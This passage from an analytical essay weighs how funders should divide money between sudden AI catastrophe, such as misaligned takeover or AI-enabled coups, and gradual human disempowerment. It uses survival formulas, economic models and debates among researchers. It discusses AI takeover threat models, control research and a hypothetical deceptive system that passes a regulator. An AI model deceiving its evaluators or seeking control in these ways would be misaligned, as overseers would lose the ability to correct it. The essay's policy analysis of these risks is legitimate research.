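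The Forethought member who doubted the value of work on gradual disempowerment also thought people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and stop them, especially with advanced AI to advise them. Krueger replied that many people do not see them coming, including much of the AI safety community, which he said had been too optimistic about companies putting safety ahead of competition. He also called it a fallacy to assume that other people will deal with a problem if it is real.

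Assuming that others will act is a fallacy if every funder does it without checking, because then nobody acts. A funder with good evidence that others will act can reasonably spend its money elsewhere. Krueger's better objection is that recognizing a social dilemma doesn't end it. Emissions, for example, kept rising for decades after governments understood climate change, partly because each country gained from cuts that others made. Visible harm is likely to attract money, but that money may achieve little without agreements that make it safe for each company or country to hold back.

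Public alarm could also come after people have lost the power to act on it, if the first stage of disempowerment is as pleasant as Duvenaud expects. Job losses are easy to see, but voters may not notice that officials have stopped needing their cooperation. Money that arrives that late would make the field look well funded without reducing the risk much.

In an online discussion with Duvenaud, a commenter argued the opposite. If millions of people who can see the problem will fail to persuade society to act, the commenter asked, why would a tiny group do better today, when the problem is harder to believe in and its solutions are harder to find? The commenter compared this group to a few people in 1990 who had $100 million a year and a mediocre reputation, and who foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of 2020. The funding figure is now far too low, but the comparison is still good.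 Those people might have trained experts or drafted laws, but they would have had to guess which platforms and politicians to prepare for.

This commenter was unsure of the argument, and it applies to sudden catastrophe as well, perhaps with more force. People also find it hard to believe in a takeover before it happens, and donors could not respond after a successful one. The agent incidents of 2026 have given some warning, but the next warning could come too late. Duvenaud himself replied that the danger of AI systems turning on their makers is still underfunded in absolute terms. He added that the split may matter less than it seems, because the two kinds of work need somewhat different skills. This is a fair point about people, since a political scientist will rarely become an alignment researcher, but money can still move freely between the two fields.

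### The money still to come

AI companies may soon generate far more philanthropy than the field has ever had. Berger told Smith that this giving could reach about $40 billion a year in the United States, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He used a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Donors would have to give away about 10 per cent of that each year to reach Berger's figure. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that this is a projection that depends on the two listings.

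The $40 billion would cover every cause, but 5 per cent for AI safety would be $2 billion a year, more than the 13 funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026. Grantmakers might need years to spend it well. Even so, a foundation that assumes today's funding totals will not change may pay for work that others would have funded in 2028.

It is less clear which side the new money will favour. If it follows Coefficient's largest grants, decisive work will soon be much less neglected, and the relative value of accumulative work will rise. The OpenAI Foundation's plans suggest a broader mix. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on technical alignment, which he now considers only one part of the problem. By June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for resilience to engineered pandemics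 and cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The first three areas are more relevant to sudden dangers, although stronger cyberdefences would also help against Kasirzadeh's gradual collapse. The foundation's economic programme is separate from these grants. As of 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the resilience grants, so nobody outside it could classify them as decisive or accumulative work.

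Donors who made their money from AI may also be slower to fund work that would reduce the value of their shares, such as research on taxing AI profits. If so, this part of accumulative work could stay neglected even as total funding for the field grows.

### Does attention to one risk take it from the other?

Critics of existential-risk research often argue that talk of doom distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. If each new supporter of one cause were lost to the other, a funder would have to subtract that loss from the benefit of any publicity campaign. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

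Participants in each experiment read five news headlines with short opening texts, all about one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter. In the third experiment, participants gave all three ratings.

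Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple testing. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

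This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop worrying about jobs or misinformation, but much weaker evidence about budgets. A participant can rate one risk highly without lowering their rating of another, whereas a foundation that spends money on one risk has less left for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also compared existential risks with immediate harms, and a participant who worries about job losses may not believe that they could add up to an existential catastrophe.

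Competition between the two causes is more plausible inside institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by feeding hype and investment, and offers the simpler explanation that the release of ChatGPT increased both investment and worry about existential risk. It gives more weight to the possibility that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation, but questions whether they owe their prominence to talk of existential risk.

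Funding for both kinds of work has grown since 2025, so neither has grown only by taking money from the other, though each might have grown faster alone. They probably compete most for the time of the few people who assess grants, since reviewing alignment proposals leaves less time for proposals about public institutions. A foundation that wants to support accumulative work without slowing its alignment grants could start by hiring someone who knows how to assess that work.

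## Does success at one kind of work change the value of the other?

The calculation has so far added the reductions in the two risks together, but humanity has to survive both. If the risks are independent, its chance of doing so is

(1 − decisive risk) × (1 − accumulative risk)

If decisive risk is 20 per cent and accumulative risk is 10 per cent, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Cutting decisive risk by one percentage point raises survival by only 0.9 points, because a gradual catastrophe might still follow. Cutting accumulative risk by one point raises survival by 0.8 points, because it helps only if no sudden catastrophe happens. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as a serious danger even for a world that escapes the faster ones.

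The accumulative figure in this formula has to be the chance of a gradual catastrophe if no sudden one comes first. For the forecaster who saw a 30 per cent chance of a sudden catastrophe, and a 40 per cent chance of a gradual one otherwise, that figure is 40 per cent, which gives a 42 per cent chance of survival. The overall chance of a gradual catastrophe, 28 per cent, already accounts for the chance of a sudden one, so using it would count that chance twice and overstate the chance of survival as about 50 per cent.

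| Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Chance of surviving both | Gain from one point less decisive risk | Gain from one point less accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 72% | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 40% | 54% | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

The second row uses rough guesses from a commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. The commenter put the probability of a direct takeover at 10 per cent and that of a group of slower outcomes, including gradual disempowerment and the loss of democracy, at about 40 per cent. Some of the slower outcomes might be reversible, so 40 per cent is probably too high for existential risk alone.

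The correction is small for moderate risks. If returns are logarithmic and the risks are equally tractable, the ideal split of resources between risks of 20 and 10 per cent moves from 67–33 to about 69–31. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one risk and faces a second, much smaller one. Slightly reducing the larger risk then improves the overall chance of survival about 24 per cent more than an equal reduction in the smaller one. He agrees that the difference is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90 per cent.

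### When a sudden catastrophe seems almost certain

At a decisive risk of 90 per cent, and under the same assumptions as before, the correction moves the ideal split from 90–10 to about 99–1, because even a complete solution to the gradual problem would raise the chance of survival only from 9 per cent to 10. The anonymous grantmaker who thinks unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly be catastrophic therefore has a good reason to leave gradual risks to others, even while taking them seriously.

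But this holds only if the grantmaker thinks money can still reduce decisive risk. If decisive risk is 90 per cent and accumulative risk is 10 per cent, accumulative work is the better buy when the same money cuts accumulative risk by more than nine times as many percentage points as it would cut decisive risk. Suppose $10 million would cut decisive risk by 0.01 points or accumulative risk by 0.2 points. The first would raise the chance of survival by 0.009 points and the second by 0.02, so a funder who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless should pay for accumulative work.

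The last row of the table is for someone pessimistic about both risks. Eliminating either one would raise survival from 1 per cent to 10, but eliminating both would raise it to 100, so for this person each kind of work is worth far more if the other succeeds. Even if decisive risk is 90 per cent and accumulative risk only 10, a breakthrough that cut decisive risk to 20 per cent would make removing each percentage point of accumulative risk eight times as valuable. People who work on gradual disempowerment should therefore want alignment research to succeed, even when they compete with alignment researchers for grants.

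A foundation can still assess small projects one at a time if it measures the percentage by which each project raises the chance of surviving the risk it addresses. Raising that chance from 80 to 81 per cent is a relative increase of 1.25 per cent, and raising it from 90 to 91 per cent is a relative increase of 1.1 per cent. For a near-certain catastrophe, a small success might raise the chance of survival from 10 to 11 per cent, a relative increase of 10 per cent.

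### Catastrophes that leave survivors

For large projects, assessing one catastrophe at a time can also mislead. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that a society may be right not to avert some catastrophes even when averting each one, considered separately, is worth the cost. Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves society poorer, which makes paying to avert the next more painful.

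In one example, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each will halve future consumption unless society pays to avert it. Under the example's assumptions about how much people mind becoming poorer, society would give up 40 per cent of its consumption, now and later, to avert one of them, but only 60 per cent to avert both. If each costs 35 per cent to avert, both projects look worthwhile when considered separately. But once society has paid for one, averting the other is worth only 33 per cent of what it has left, so it does best to avert only one.

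The example also shows why the severity of a catastrophe matters. Society would pay 33 per cent to avert one of the two catastrophes if it were the only threat, and 40 per cent if both threatened. In the survival formula, a second threat makes averting the first less valuable. The effects are opposite because Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes leave survivors, who suffer more from each further loss, whereas extinction leaves nobody to benefit from the other success. Their reasoning therefore fits the smaller disruptions in Kasirzadeh's scenario, such as a market crash in a country that has already lost jobs to automation, while the survival formula fits the existential catastrophe at the end.

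Martin and Pindyck also warn against dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then deciding what else to do. In their example, society would give up half its consumption to avert the first of three catastrophes, and averting it would cost a third of consumption. Society would give up three eighths to avert either of the others, which would cost a fifth each to avert. If it could avert only one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better than that, but averting only the second and third would be best. A planner who started by averting the first would miss the best plan.

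This interdependence comes from costs that are large compared with the whole economy, so a foundation with $100 million can mostly ignore it. But a government that followed Jones's baseline and spent 15.8 per cent of GDP on reducing AI risk would have to compare whole programmes, including how much each would leave people to live on.

### Should alignment come first?

The survival formula assumes that progress on one risk leaves the other unchanged. A common argument for starting with decisive risk rests on the opposite assumption. According to this argument, if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their remaining problems, so alignment is the only problem that needs work now. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and reject it.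 In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that people could respond to the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, whereas it may be too late to respond to a takeover or a coup by the time the danger is apparent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work should wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value. But a problem can safely wait only if AI that can help solve it arrives before the problem does, and before the chance to solve it is gone.

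Some problems will probably arrive before AI that can help solve them. AI might distort public debate, for example, before it can help govern its effects on debate. People might also use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company, then control the superintelligence that comes later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that this danger comes earlier than an AI takeover, because a takeover is easier when powerful people are willing to help.

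Other problems arrive late but need early action, for several reasons:

- **Precedents:** Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how large their drone armies become.
- **Delays:** Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives also tend to hold their posts for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in place.
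- **Uncertainty about who will win:** The United States and China could agree now that whoever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to sign.

The last of these applies to gradual disempowerment. Citizens can secure a legal claim on AI profits most easily while governments still need their work and taxes, and while nobody knows who will own the most valuable systems. An aligned AI could draft a better law in 2035, but by then the people the law was meant to protect might have lost the power to get it passed. MacAskill and Moorhouse include new competitive pressures and the concentration of power among the challenges whose windows for action may close early. Research with no such deadline can wait. A good candidate is the theory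 of how civilisations shape their members, which Douglas already expects to need help from aligned AI.

The argument for waiting also depends on how people avoid the sudden catastrophe. If they align superintelligence, they gain a capable helper, but if they pause AI development or closely restrict systems they don't trust, they may survive without one. The argument therefore supports alignment research more than it supports other work on decisive risk.

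A good chance of help from aligned AI reduces the value of accumulative work but does not eliminate it. Suppose there is an even chance that aligned AI would solve the gradual problem whatever people did beforehand. At 20 and 10 per cent, accumulative work that would have added 0.8 points to survival now adds 0.4. This change is much smaller than those from counting accumulative funding in different ways. To cut the value of the work to a tenth, a funder would have to be 90 per cent sure that the AI would succeed unaided.

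### Would anybody act on the advice?

Greenblatt and several people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* discussed at length how likely aligned AI is to solve the gradual problem. Greenblatt argued that if AI systems faithfully served the people they worked for, those people would ask where a proposed way of running a government or a company might lead, and would choose something else if the answer was that everyone would lose power. He found it hard to believe that very powerful people would never ask. He also expected people to have AI representatives looking after their interests.

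Kulveit replied with an imaginary conversation in which a user asks a helpful, honest and harmless AI whether society is on a path to disempowerment. The AI confirms this and says the remedy is a massive reform of government. But it can't advise on how to bring that about, because doing so would be illegal and government-aligned systems are monitoring it, so it offers some mental health advice instead.

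The joke rests on a real conflict between the two kinds of work. Developers may reduce the danger of a takeover by building AI that obeys the authorities and refuses to help destabilise them, but the same restrictions could make it useless to citizens whose government is slowly ceasing to need them. This shows only that some safe systems would be poor advisers. Developers could allow an AI to help with petitions, lawsuits and election campaigns while forbidding it to help with a violent revolt, so the conflict depends partly on what they forbid.

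Kulveit also relied on his view that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. This view is less convincing for leaders who have learned that their institution will soon discard them too, because self-interest would then push them to resist.

Another participant argued that not everybody would have to listen to the advice. People who ignored their advisers would lose some influence, but those who listened would keep theirs, so humanity as a whole would not lose control. Somebody else replied that some problems need nearly everyone to cooperate. Suppose half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to stop companies from cutting back on oversight of AI, while the other half refuse to take part. The race to cut oversight would continue, even though half of the decision-makers followed good advice. The first argument therefore works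 for decisions people can make separately, such as how to invest their savings, but not for a race, where the refusal of a few can undo the restraint of the rest.

Much of the disagreement was about whether keeping people in charge is a temporary or permanent disadvantage. One participant described two rival teams of humans and AI. The first team asks its AI for as much power as possible by the end of the week, and the second asks for the same, provided the humans stay in charge. The participant predicted that the first team would win, but that its humans would no longer have power. Greenblatt objected that both teams might survive, and that safety could set the second team back once without putting it at a continuing disadvantage.

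It matters whether caution sets a rival back once or continually. If two rivals start out equal and one loses a tenth of its resources to caution once, it remains 90 per cent as large as the other. If caution makes it fall 5 per cent further behind every month, it will be less than a twentieth of its rival's size after five years. Good advice would probably be enough in the first case, but in the second the rivals would need an agreement. Duvenaud asked how difficult it would be to coordinate a way out of such a race. He thought people might be fine if it was easy, but might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open" if it was hard.

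### Could stronger institutions do the work of alignment?

Work that reduces accumulative risk can also reduce decisive risk. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* said that a decent part of his interest in the subject came from believing that gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, much as races between companies do. A society that has already handed its army and administration to AI has fewer ways to stop a hostile system. With decisive risk at 20 per cent and accumulative risk at 10 per cent, a project that removes one point of accumulative risk is worth more than a project that removes one point of decisive risk if the first project also removes more than about a ninth of a point of decisive risk.

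Some critics go much further and argue that work on human weaknesses could largely replace research on superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs this reasoning as the argument from human frailty. Frailty here includes recklessness, limited foresight and selfishness, in organisations as well as in individuals. In slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

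1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human frailty.
2. Reducing the relevant frailties would therefore reduce the existential risk.
3. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. If so, there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The first premise can be disputed, because researchers working separately might each act sensibly yet together produce something dangerous. A defender could call their failure to coordinate a human frailty too. But if every harm from technology is attributed to human frailty, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to fund.

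The fourth premise is the weakest. Even if better judgement would prevent every AI catastrophe, people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which judgements matter. A careful, honest regulator can still approve a deceptive system if nobody has developed a test for deception. The premise also assumes that people can overcome their weaknesses well enough and in time, but with superintelligence they may have only one chance.

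The argument would be right about the next grant if, for example, tests caught 90 per cent of dangerous systems but companies and governments acted on only 20 per cent of the warnings. They would then stop 18 per cent of the dangerous systems. Perfect tests would raise this only to 20 per cent, while acting on 30 per cent of the warnings would raise it to 27 per cent, so the foundation should pay for better institutions. If the tests caught 20 per cent of dangerous systems and companies and governments acted on 90 per cent of the warnings, it should pay for better tests.

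The argument from human frailty thus has the same flaw as the argument for leaving everything to aligned AI. Both go from the plausible claim that one kind of work helps the other to the conclusion that the other is barely needed. That conclusion would follow only if the help were nearly certain and nearly complete.

### When reducing one risk raises the other

Some projects lower one risk and raise the other. A single international project to build advanced AI, which a member of Forethought tentatively suggested, would ease the competition that pushes companies to cut corners on safety and replace people. It would also give a very small group control of the most powerful technology in the world. They could stage a coup, which would be a decisive catastrophe, or slowly stop answering to everyone else, which would be an accumulative one.

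Suppose that the project would cut decisive risk from 20 to 15 per cent, even after allowing for a coup. If it also raised accumulative risk from 10 to 15 per cent, the chance of survival would rise only from 72 to 72.25 per cent. If it raised accumulative risk to 16 per cent, the chance of survival would fall to 71.4 per cent. A funder who looked only at decisive risk would consider the project a large success in both cases.

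*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for any one group to take control, but it could also increase competition and create more opportunities for misuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse would therefore still restrict dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons. They think the United States and China could agree in advance to share benefits, which might avoid part of this trade-off. Such an agreement would reduce the reward for winning the race without requiring either country to hand its AI to a joint project.

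Kasirzadeh proposes a different way to combine central and local control, through a tiered framework that would use existing institutions where possible. For decisive risk, she wants central oversight similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risks that build up across a banking system.

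Under the framework, an international agency could inspect every leading laboratory without owning or running one, so it would concentrate less power than a single AI project would. The local bodies could also notice harms that a distant inspector would miss, such as public agencies losing the staff who could overrule their software.

The framework lacks a way to settle conflicts. If the central agency wanted only three companies to develop advanced AI because three are easier to inspect, a competition authority might object that this gave those companies too much power. Kasirzadeh doesn't explain who would decide. She acknowledges that nobody yet knows which early warning signals would show that a system was close to a critical threshold, and the local bodies would need those signals to know when to act. Monitoring alone would not restrain a state that gained from ignoring the warnings.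 The inspectors could also come to depend on AI they no longer understood, so that the agency meant to prevent sudden catastrophe was itself gradually disempowered.

### How shared work makes the split matter less

Work that reduces the risk of both sudden and gradual catastrophe avoids some of these conflicts. Martin and Pindyck give the example of a policy that averts both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism. They treat the two as a single, more frequent catastrophe, so the policy's value includes the benefit of averting both. A funder should assess shared work on AI the same way, because a project judged separately against each risk could be rejected twice even though its combined benefits justify funding it.

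MacAskill and Moorhouse favour work that improves decision-making in general, partly because it would also help with problems that nobody has foreseen. They suggest AI tools that check claims in real time, make forecasts, or keep politicians informed about the most important issues. Such tools could help a government notice a dangerous system and help voters notice that they were losing influence. They also suggest working out in advance what an AI should do in unusual, high-stakes situations. For instance, developers might tell it to obey both the US constitution and the president, and the president might then give an order that seems unconstitutional. A good rule for refusing such orders could prevent a sudden coup and stop officials from gradually using AI to escape legal limits.

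A project that reduces both risks can be better than a specialised one even if it reduces each risk by less. If the risk of decisive catastrophe is 20 per cent and the risk of gradual catastrophe is 10 per cent, a shared project is better than a specialised project that costs the same and removes one percentage point of decisive risk, as long as the shared project removes more than about 0.53 points of each risk.

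Shared work also reduces what a foundation loses if it specialises in the wrong risk. Suppose $100 million of specialised work would raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points if it targeted the right risk but only 0.5 if it targeted the wrong one, and the foundation can't tell which risk is the right one. The same money spent on shared work would add 1.5 points. Assume returns don't diminish. If the foundation spends everything on one risk, it gains either 2 points or 0.5, a difference of 1.5. If it spends $60 million on shared work and $40 million on one risk, it gains 1.7 points when it chooses well and 1.1 when it chooses badly, a difference of 0.6. With even odds of choosing well, the average gain rises from 1.25 points to 1.4.

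These advantages shrink as one risk comes to dominate. If the split is 90 per cent decisive and 10 per cent accumulative, a shared project must be at least 90 per cent as effective against decisive risk as a specialised one, because its effect on accumulative risk adds little. A funder who expects a sudden catastrophe should therefore support interpretability or better decision-making only if that work is nearly the best available way to prevent one.

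## Is the real disagreement about probability or about what can be done?

Two funders may want to divide money differently between sudden and gradual catastrophe because they disagree about which is more likely. Or they may agree on both probabilities but disagree about what money can achieve. Better forecasts could resolve the first disagreement but would not necessarily resolve the second.

To find out whether funders disagree about probability or about what can be done, we can look for each funder's crux, a belief that would change her conclusion if it changed. If she would still prefer nearly the same split of resources after adopting her opponent's probabilities and keeping all her other beliefs, probability is not her crux.

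### Comparing the spreads

Under logarithmic returns, the ideal ratio of spending on decisive risks to spending on accumulative risks is the ratio of their probabilities multiplied by the ratio of their tractabilities. Doubling either of these ratios doubles the ideal spending ratio, so the one people disagree about more matters more to the dispute.

Suppose people's estimates of the probability ratio vary tenfold and their estimates of the tractability ratio vary a hundredfold, both centred on equality. A person at one extreme thinks a sudden catastrophe is about 3.2 times as likely as a gradual one, and that work on sudden catastrophe is ten times as tractable as work on gradual catastrophe. A person at the other extreme believes the reverse. Their ideal spending ratios differ by a factor of 1,000 (10 × 100), so tractability accounts for two thirds of the spread on a logarithmic scale.

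| What people still disagree about | Ideal share for decisive work, from one extreme to the other |
|---|---|
| Probability and tractability | 3% to 97% |
| Tractability only | 9% to 91% |
| Probability only | 24% to 76% |

In this example, complete agreement on the probabilities would hardly narrow the range.

The two-thirds figure assumes that people with extreme views on probability also have extreme views on tractability, in the same direction. If the two beliefs were unrelated but similarly distributed, tractability would account for 80 per cent of the variance. The beliefs can also offset each other, so two funders could disagree about both and still make the same grants. A funder who thinks sudden catastrophe is four times as likely as gradual, and both kinds of work equally tractable, wants an 80–20 split. So does a funder who thinks gradual catastrophe is twice as likely but decisive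 work is eight times as tractable.

Almost nobody publishes either ratio, so we don't know how widely they vary. A tenfold range for probability seems reasonable, given that the middle half of answers about a single scenario in Clarke and colleagues' survey ran from 5 to 20 per cent. A hundredfold range for tractability requires stronger opinions. If each doubling of spending removes 10 per cent of one risk, a risk one tenth as tractable would need about ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the money, to shrink by the same amount. Somebody who suspects that structural barriers block most work on institutions could believe in a tenfold difference in tractability, but most people would probably choose a smaller one.

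### Funding only work on superintelligence

*My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, by an anonymous grantmaker, argues mainly from probability and severity. The grantmaker thinks unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly be catastrophic and rates the other dangers from AI much lower, so the strategy supports only projects that might delay or prevent unaligned superintelligence. The grantmaker especially wants to improve the odds that an aligned superintelligence comes first.

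Such projects include alignment theory ambitious enough to apply to strongly superintelligent systems, and efforts to get automated researchers to develop that theory instead of just running more experiments. The grantmaker also likes preparations for superintelligence arriving late, when theorists would have more time. Courses that explain the danger to newcomers qualify if they focus on superintelligence. Most grants will be under $50,000, which limits them to individuals and very small organisations.

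The grantmaker mostly declines to fund three popular kinds of safety work. Evaluations can provide warning of a misaligned superintelligence but can't fix it, and the grantmaker considers them massively overfunded. Interpretability may help developers make models dangerously capable before it helps them align those models. Control, which tries to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be misaligned, is not enough for superintelligence, as the field's founders acknowledge.

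These refusals are judgements about what works, not consequences of the probability of a sudden catastrophe, and the case for funding nothing else depends on them more than it first appears. Suppose decisive risk is 60 per cent, accumulative risk is 20 per cent, and the two are equally tractable. Since humanity has to survive both, the ideal split for the field is about 86–14. If others already spend $1.5 billion on decisive work and $370 million on accumulative work, as in an earlier example, the next dollar does only about 1.5 times as much good on the decisive side, and a small change in tractability would make accumulative work the better use of it.

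If only $50 million of the $1.5 billion pays for work that could succeed against superintelligence, and doubling that $50 million would remove the same share of the risk, the advantage rises to about 44 times. A donor who shared the grantmaker's probabilities but thought interpretability and control were promising would therefore have a much weaker reason to ignore gradual risks.

### Where other people's cruxes lie

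Few participants in this debate have said exactly what would change their minds. The last column of the table infers it from their arguments.

| Whose position | What they favour | Main ground | What would probably change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmaker in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* | Only work on superintelligence | Probability and severity | Evidence that superintelligence would be safe by default, or is very far off |
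| Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* | Work on misalignment and AI-enabled coups | Probability | A convincing account of how even the elite would lose power to aligned AI |
| Garfinkel | Perhaps decisive work, even if other scenarios are likelier | Tractability | Evidence that achievable institutions would prevent the other dangers |
| Sceptical Forethought member | Other work over gradual disempowerment | Probability, severity and tractability | Probably no single finding |
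| Krueger | More work on gradual disempowerment | Importance and neglect | Evidence that others will solve the problem, or that research cannot make it tractable |
| Kulveit | More work on gradual disempowerment | Importance and neglect | A credible plan that already has enough support |
| Greenblatt | Mainly work on misalignment | Aligned AI would help people keep power | Evidence that keeping people in charge is a lasting disadvantage |
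| Duvenaud | More work on both | Neglect, and how ready each field is for money | Evidence that one field can no longer use more money well |

Garfinkel is the clearest example of someone whose priorities depend on what can be done, because he already accepts that the scenario he would work on may be the less likely one. Persuading him that gradual dangers are twice as probable as he thought might therefore do little to change his priorities.

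Duvenaud, on the gradual side of the debate, also shows that funding advice can be only loosely connected to probability. He told Wiblin that the risk of gradual disempowerment is high, but he still considers work on AI systems that turn on their makers underfunded.

The Forethought member is harder to persuade because the doubts compound. If each of three doubts halves the value of work on gradual disempowerment, the work seems worth an eighth of what it otherwise would, and fully resolving one doubt would raise that only to a quarter. Krueger thought one of them might be a crux, namely whether the more likely futures would be bad or merely "alien". That is a question of values, which neither a forecast nor a trial of new institutions would answer.

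*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about debates over AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises in such debates into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. That division is useful here because Davidson and Kulveit partly disagree about the definition of "aligned", which they could settle quickly, whereas Garfinkel's doubt about institutions is causal and might take decades to resolve. A funder who treats both as differences in probability will pay for forecasts that can't help resolve either one.

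### Would aligned AI fix the gradual problem?

Greenblatt's reason for giving gradual disempowerment less weight affects both probability and tractability. If aligned AI would help people keep their power whatever they did beforehand, a gradual catastrophe is less likely and preparing for it achieves less. A funder can account for this belief by lowering either the probability or the tractability, but lowering both would count it twice.

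Disagreement about whether aligned AI would solve the gradual problem can matter almost as much as a tenfold disagreement about probability. Suppose decisive risk is 20 per cent, accumulative risk would be 10 per cent without help from aligned AI, and both are equally tractable. A funder who sees a 10 per cent chance that aligned AI would solve the gradual problem would put about 69 per cent of the budget towards decisive risk, while one who sees a 90 per cent chance would put about 95 per cent there.

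Duvenaud gives this view some support. He suggests that gradual disempowerment may be a subset or extension of the alignment problem, since AI systems aligned with one person or organisation would naturally start working on it for them. But in another discussion, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* was unsure whether such help would be enough, and said the crux was whether collective action problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together".

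The co-author's example is an arms race between neighbouring states that all have AI diplomats. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. Or they might compete to be the first to commit to a position they couldn't back down from, while states with weaker diplomats refused any complicated deal for fear of losing power later. Greater intelligence helps in the first case but may make the second worse.

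Greenblatt used another race to show that caution could reduce a company's chance of winning without making its position hopeless. Two AI companies compete, and only one cares about keeping its people in control. That company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. If it spends a month on safety, its chance of winning falls from a half to a third. If that month gives it an even chance of solving alignment, its chance of winning with its people in control is a sixth. Greenblatt considers this a serious danger, but classes it as a misalignment risk. A funder who accepted his whole analysis would still have to ask whether the loss of control was abrupt before counting it as decisive risk.

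### When probability decides the split

Estimates of probability can differ by more than estimates of tractability, because tractability has practical limits and a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose a funder puts sudden catastrophe at 10 per cent and gradual catastrophe at 0.01 per cent. Even if work on gradual catastrophe were 100 times as tractable, it would deserve only about 9 per cent of the field's money. This funder and one who puts both risks at 10 per cent should argue about probability first.

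Near-certainty has a similar effect. Because humanity must survive both dangers, the best split of resources depends on the odds of each catastrophe, which are its probability divided by the probability of avoiding it. Raising the probability of sudden catastrophe from 90 to 99 per cent increases it by only a tenth but multiplies the odds by eleven, from 9 to 99. If accumulative risk is 10 per cent and the two risks are equally tractable, the ideal share for accumulative work then falls from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

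That calculation assumes that money still removes the same share of decisive risk, which somebody 99 per cent sure of catastrophe may well doubt. Tractability often depends on what the world is like, and so does probability. Suppose that keeping people in charge of companies and governments puts them either at a one-off disadvantage or at a continuing one:

| Disadvantage from keeping people in charge | Chance of gradual catastrophe | Share of that risk removed by doubling spending | Reduction in risk |
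|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 4% | 25% | 1 percentage point |
| Continuing | 40% | 0.5% | 0.2 percentage points |

Two funders agree on every figure in this invented table, but the optimist is 90 per cent sure that the disadvantage is one-off and the pessimist is 90 per cent sure that it continues. The pessimist puts the probability of gradual catastrophe at 36 per cent and the optimist puts it at less than 8. Yet doubling spending lowers the risk by about 0.28 percentage points by the pessimist's estimate and 0.92 by the optimist's. The pessimist therefore has less reason to pay for work against the catastrophe, despite thinking it more likely.

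These two disagree about how likely the disadvantage is to continue, though they might say they disagree about tractability. Evidence on that likelihood would bring their views closer together.

Averaging the inputs separately also gives the wrong answer here. A funder who thinks the two cases equally likely would put the average risk at 22 per cent and the average share removed by doubling at 12.75 per cent. Multiplying these gives 2.8 points, but the correct figure is 0.6, the average of the last column. The foundation should therefore ask its advisers how tractable a risk would be in the futures where it is serious, not just how tractable it is in general.

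### What happened when experts looked for their cruxes

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an unusually thorough attempt to find out why people disagree about the total risk. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

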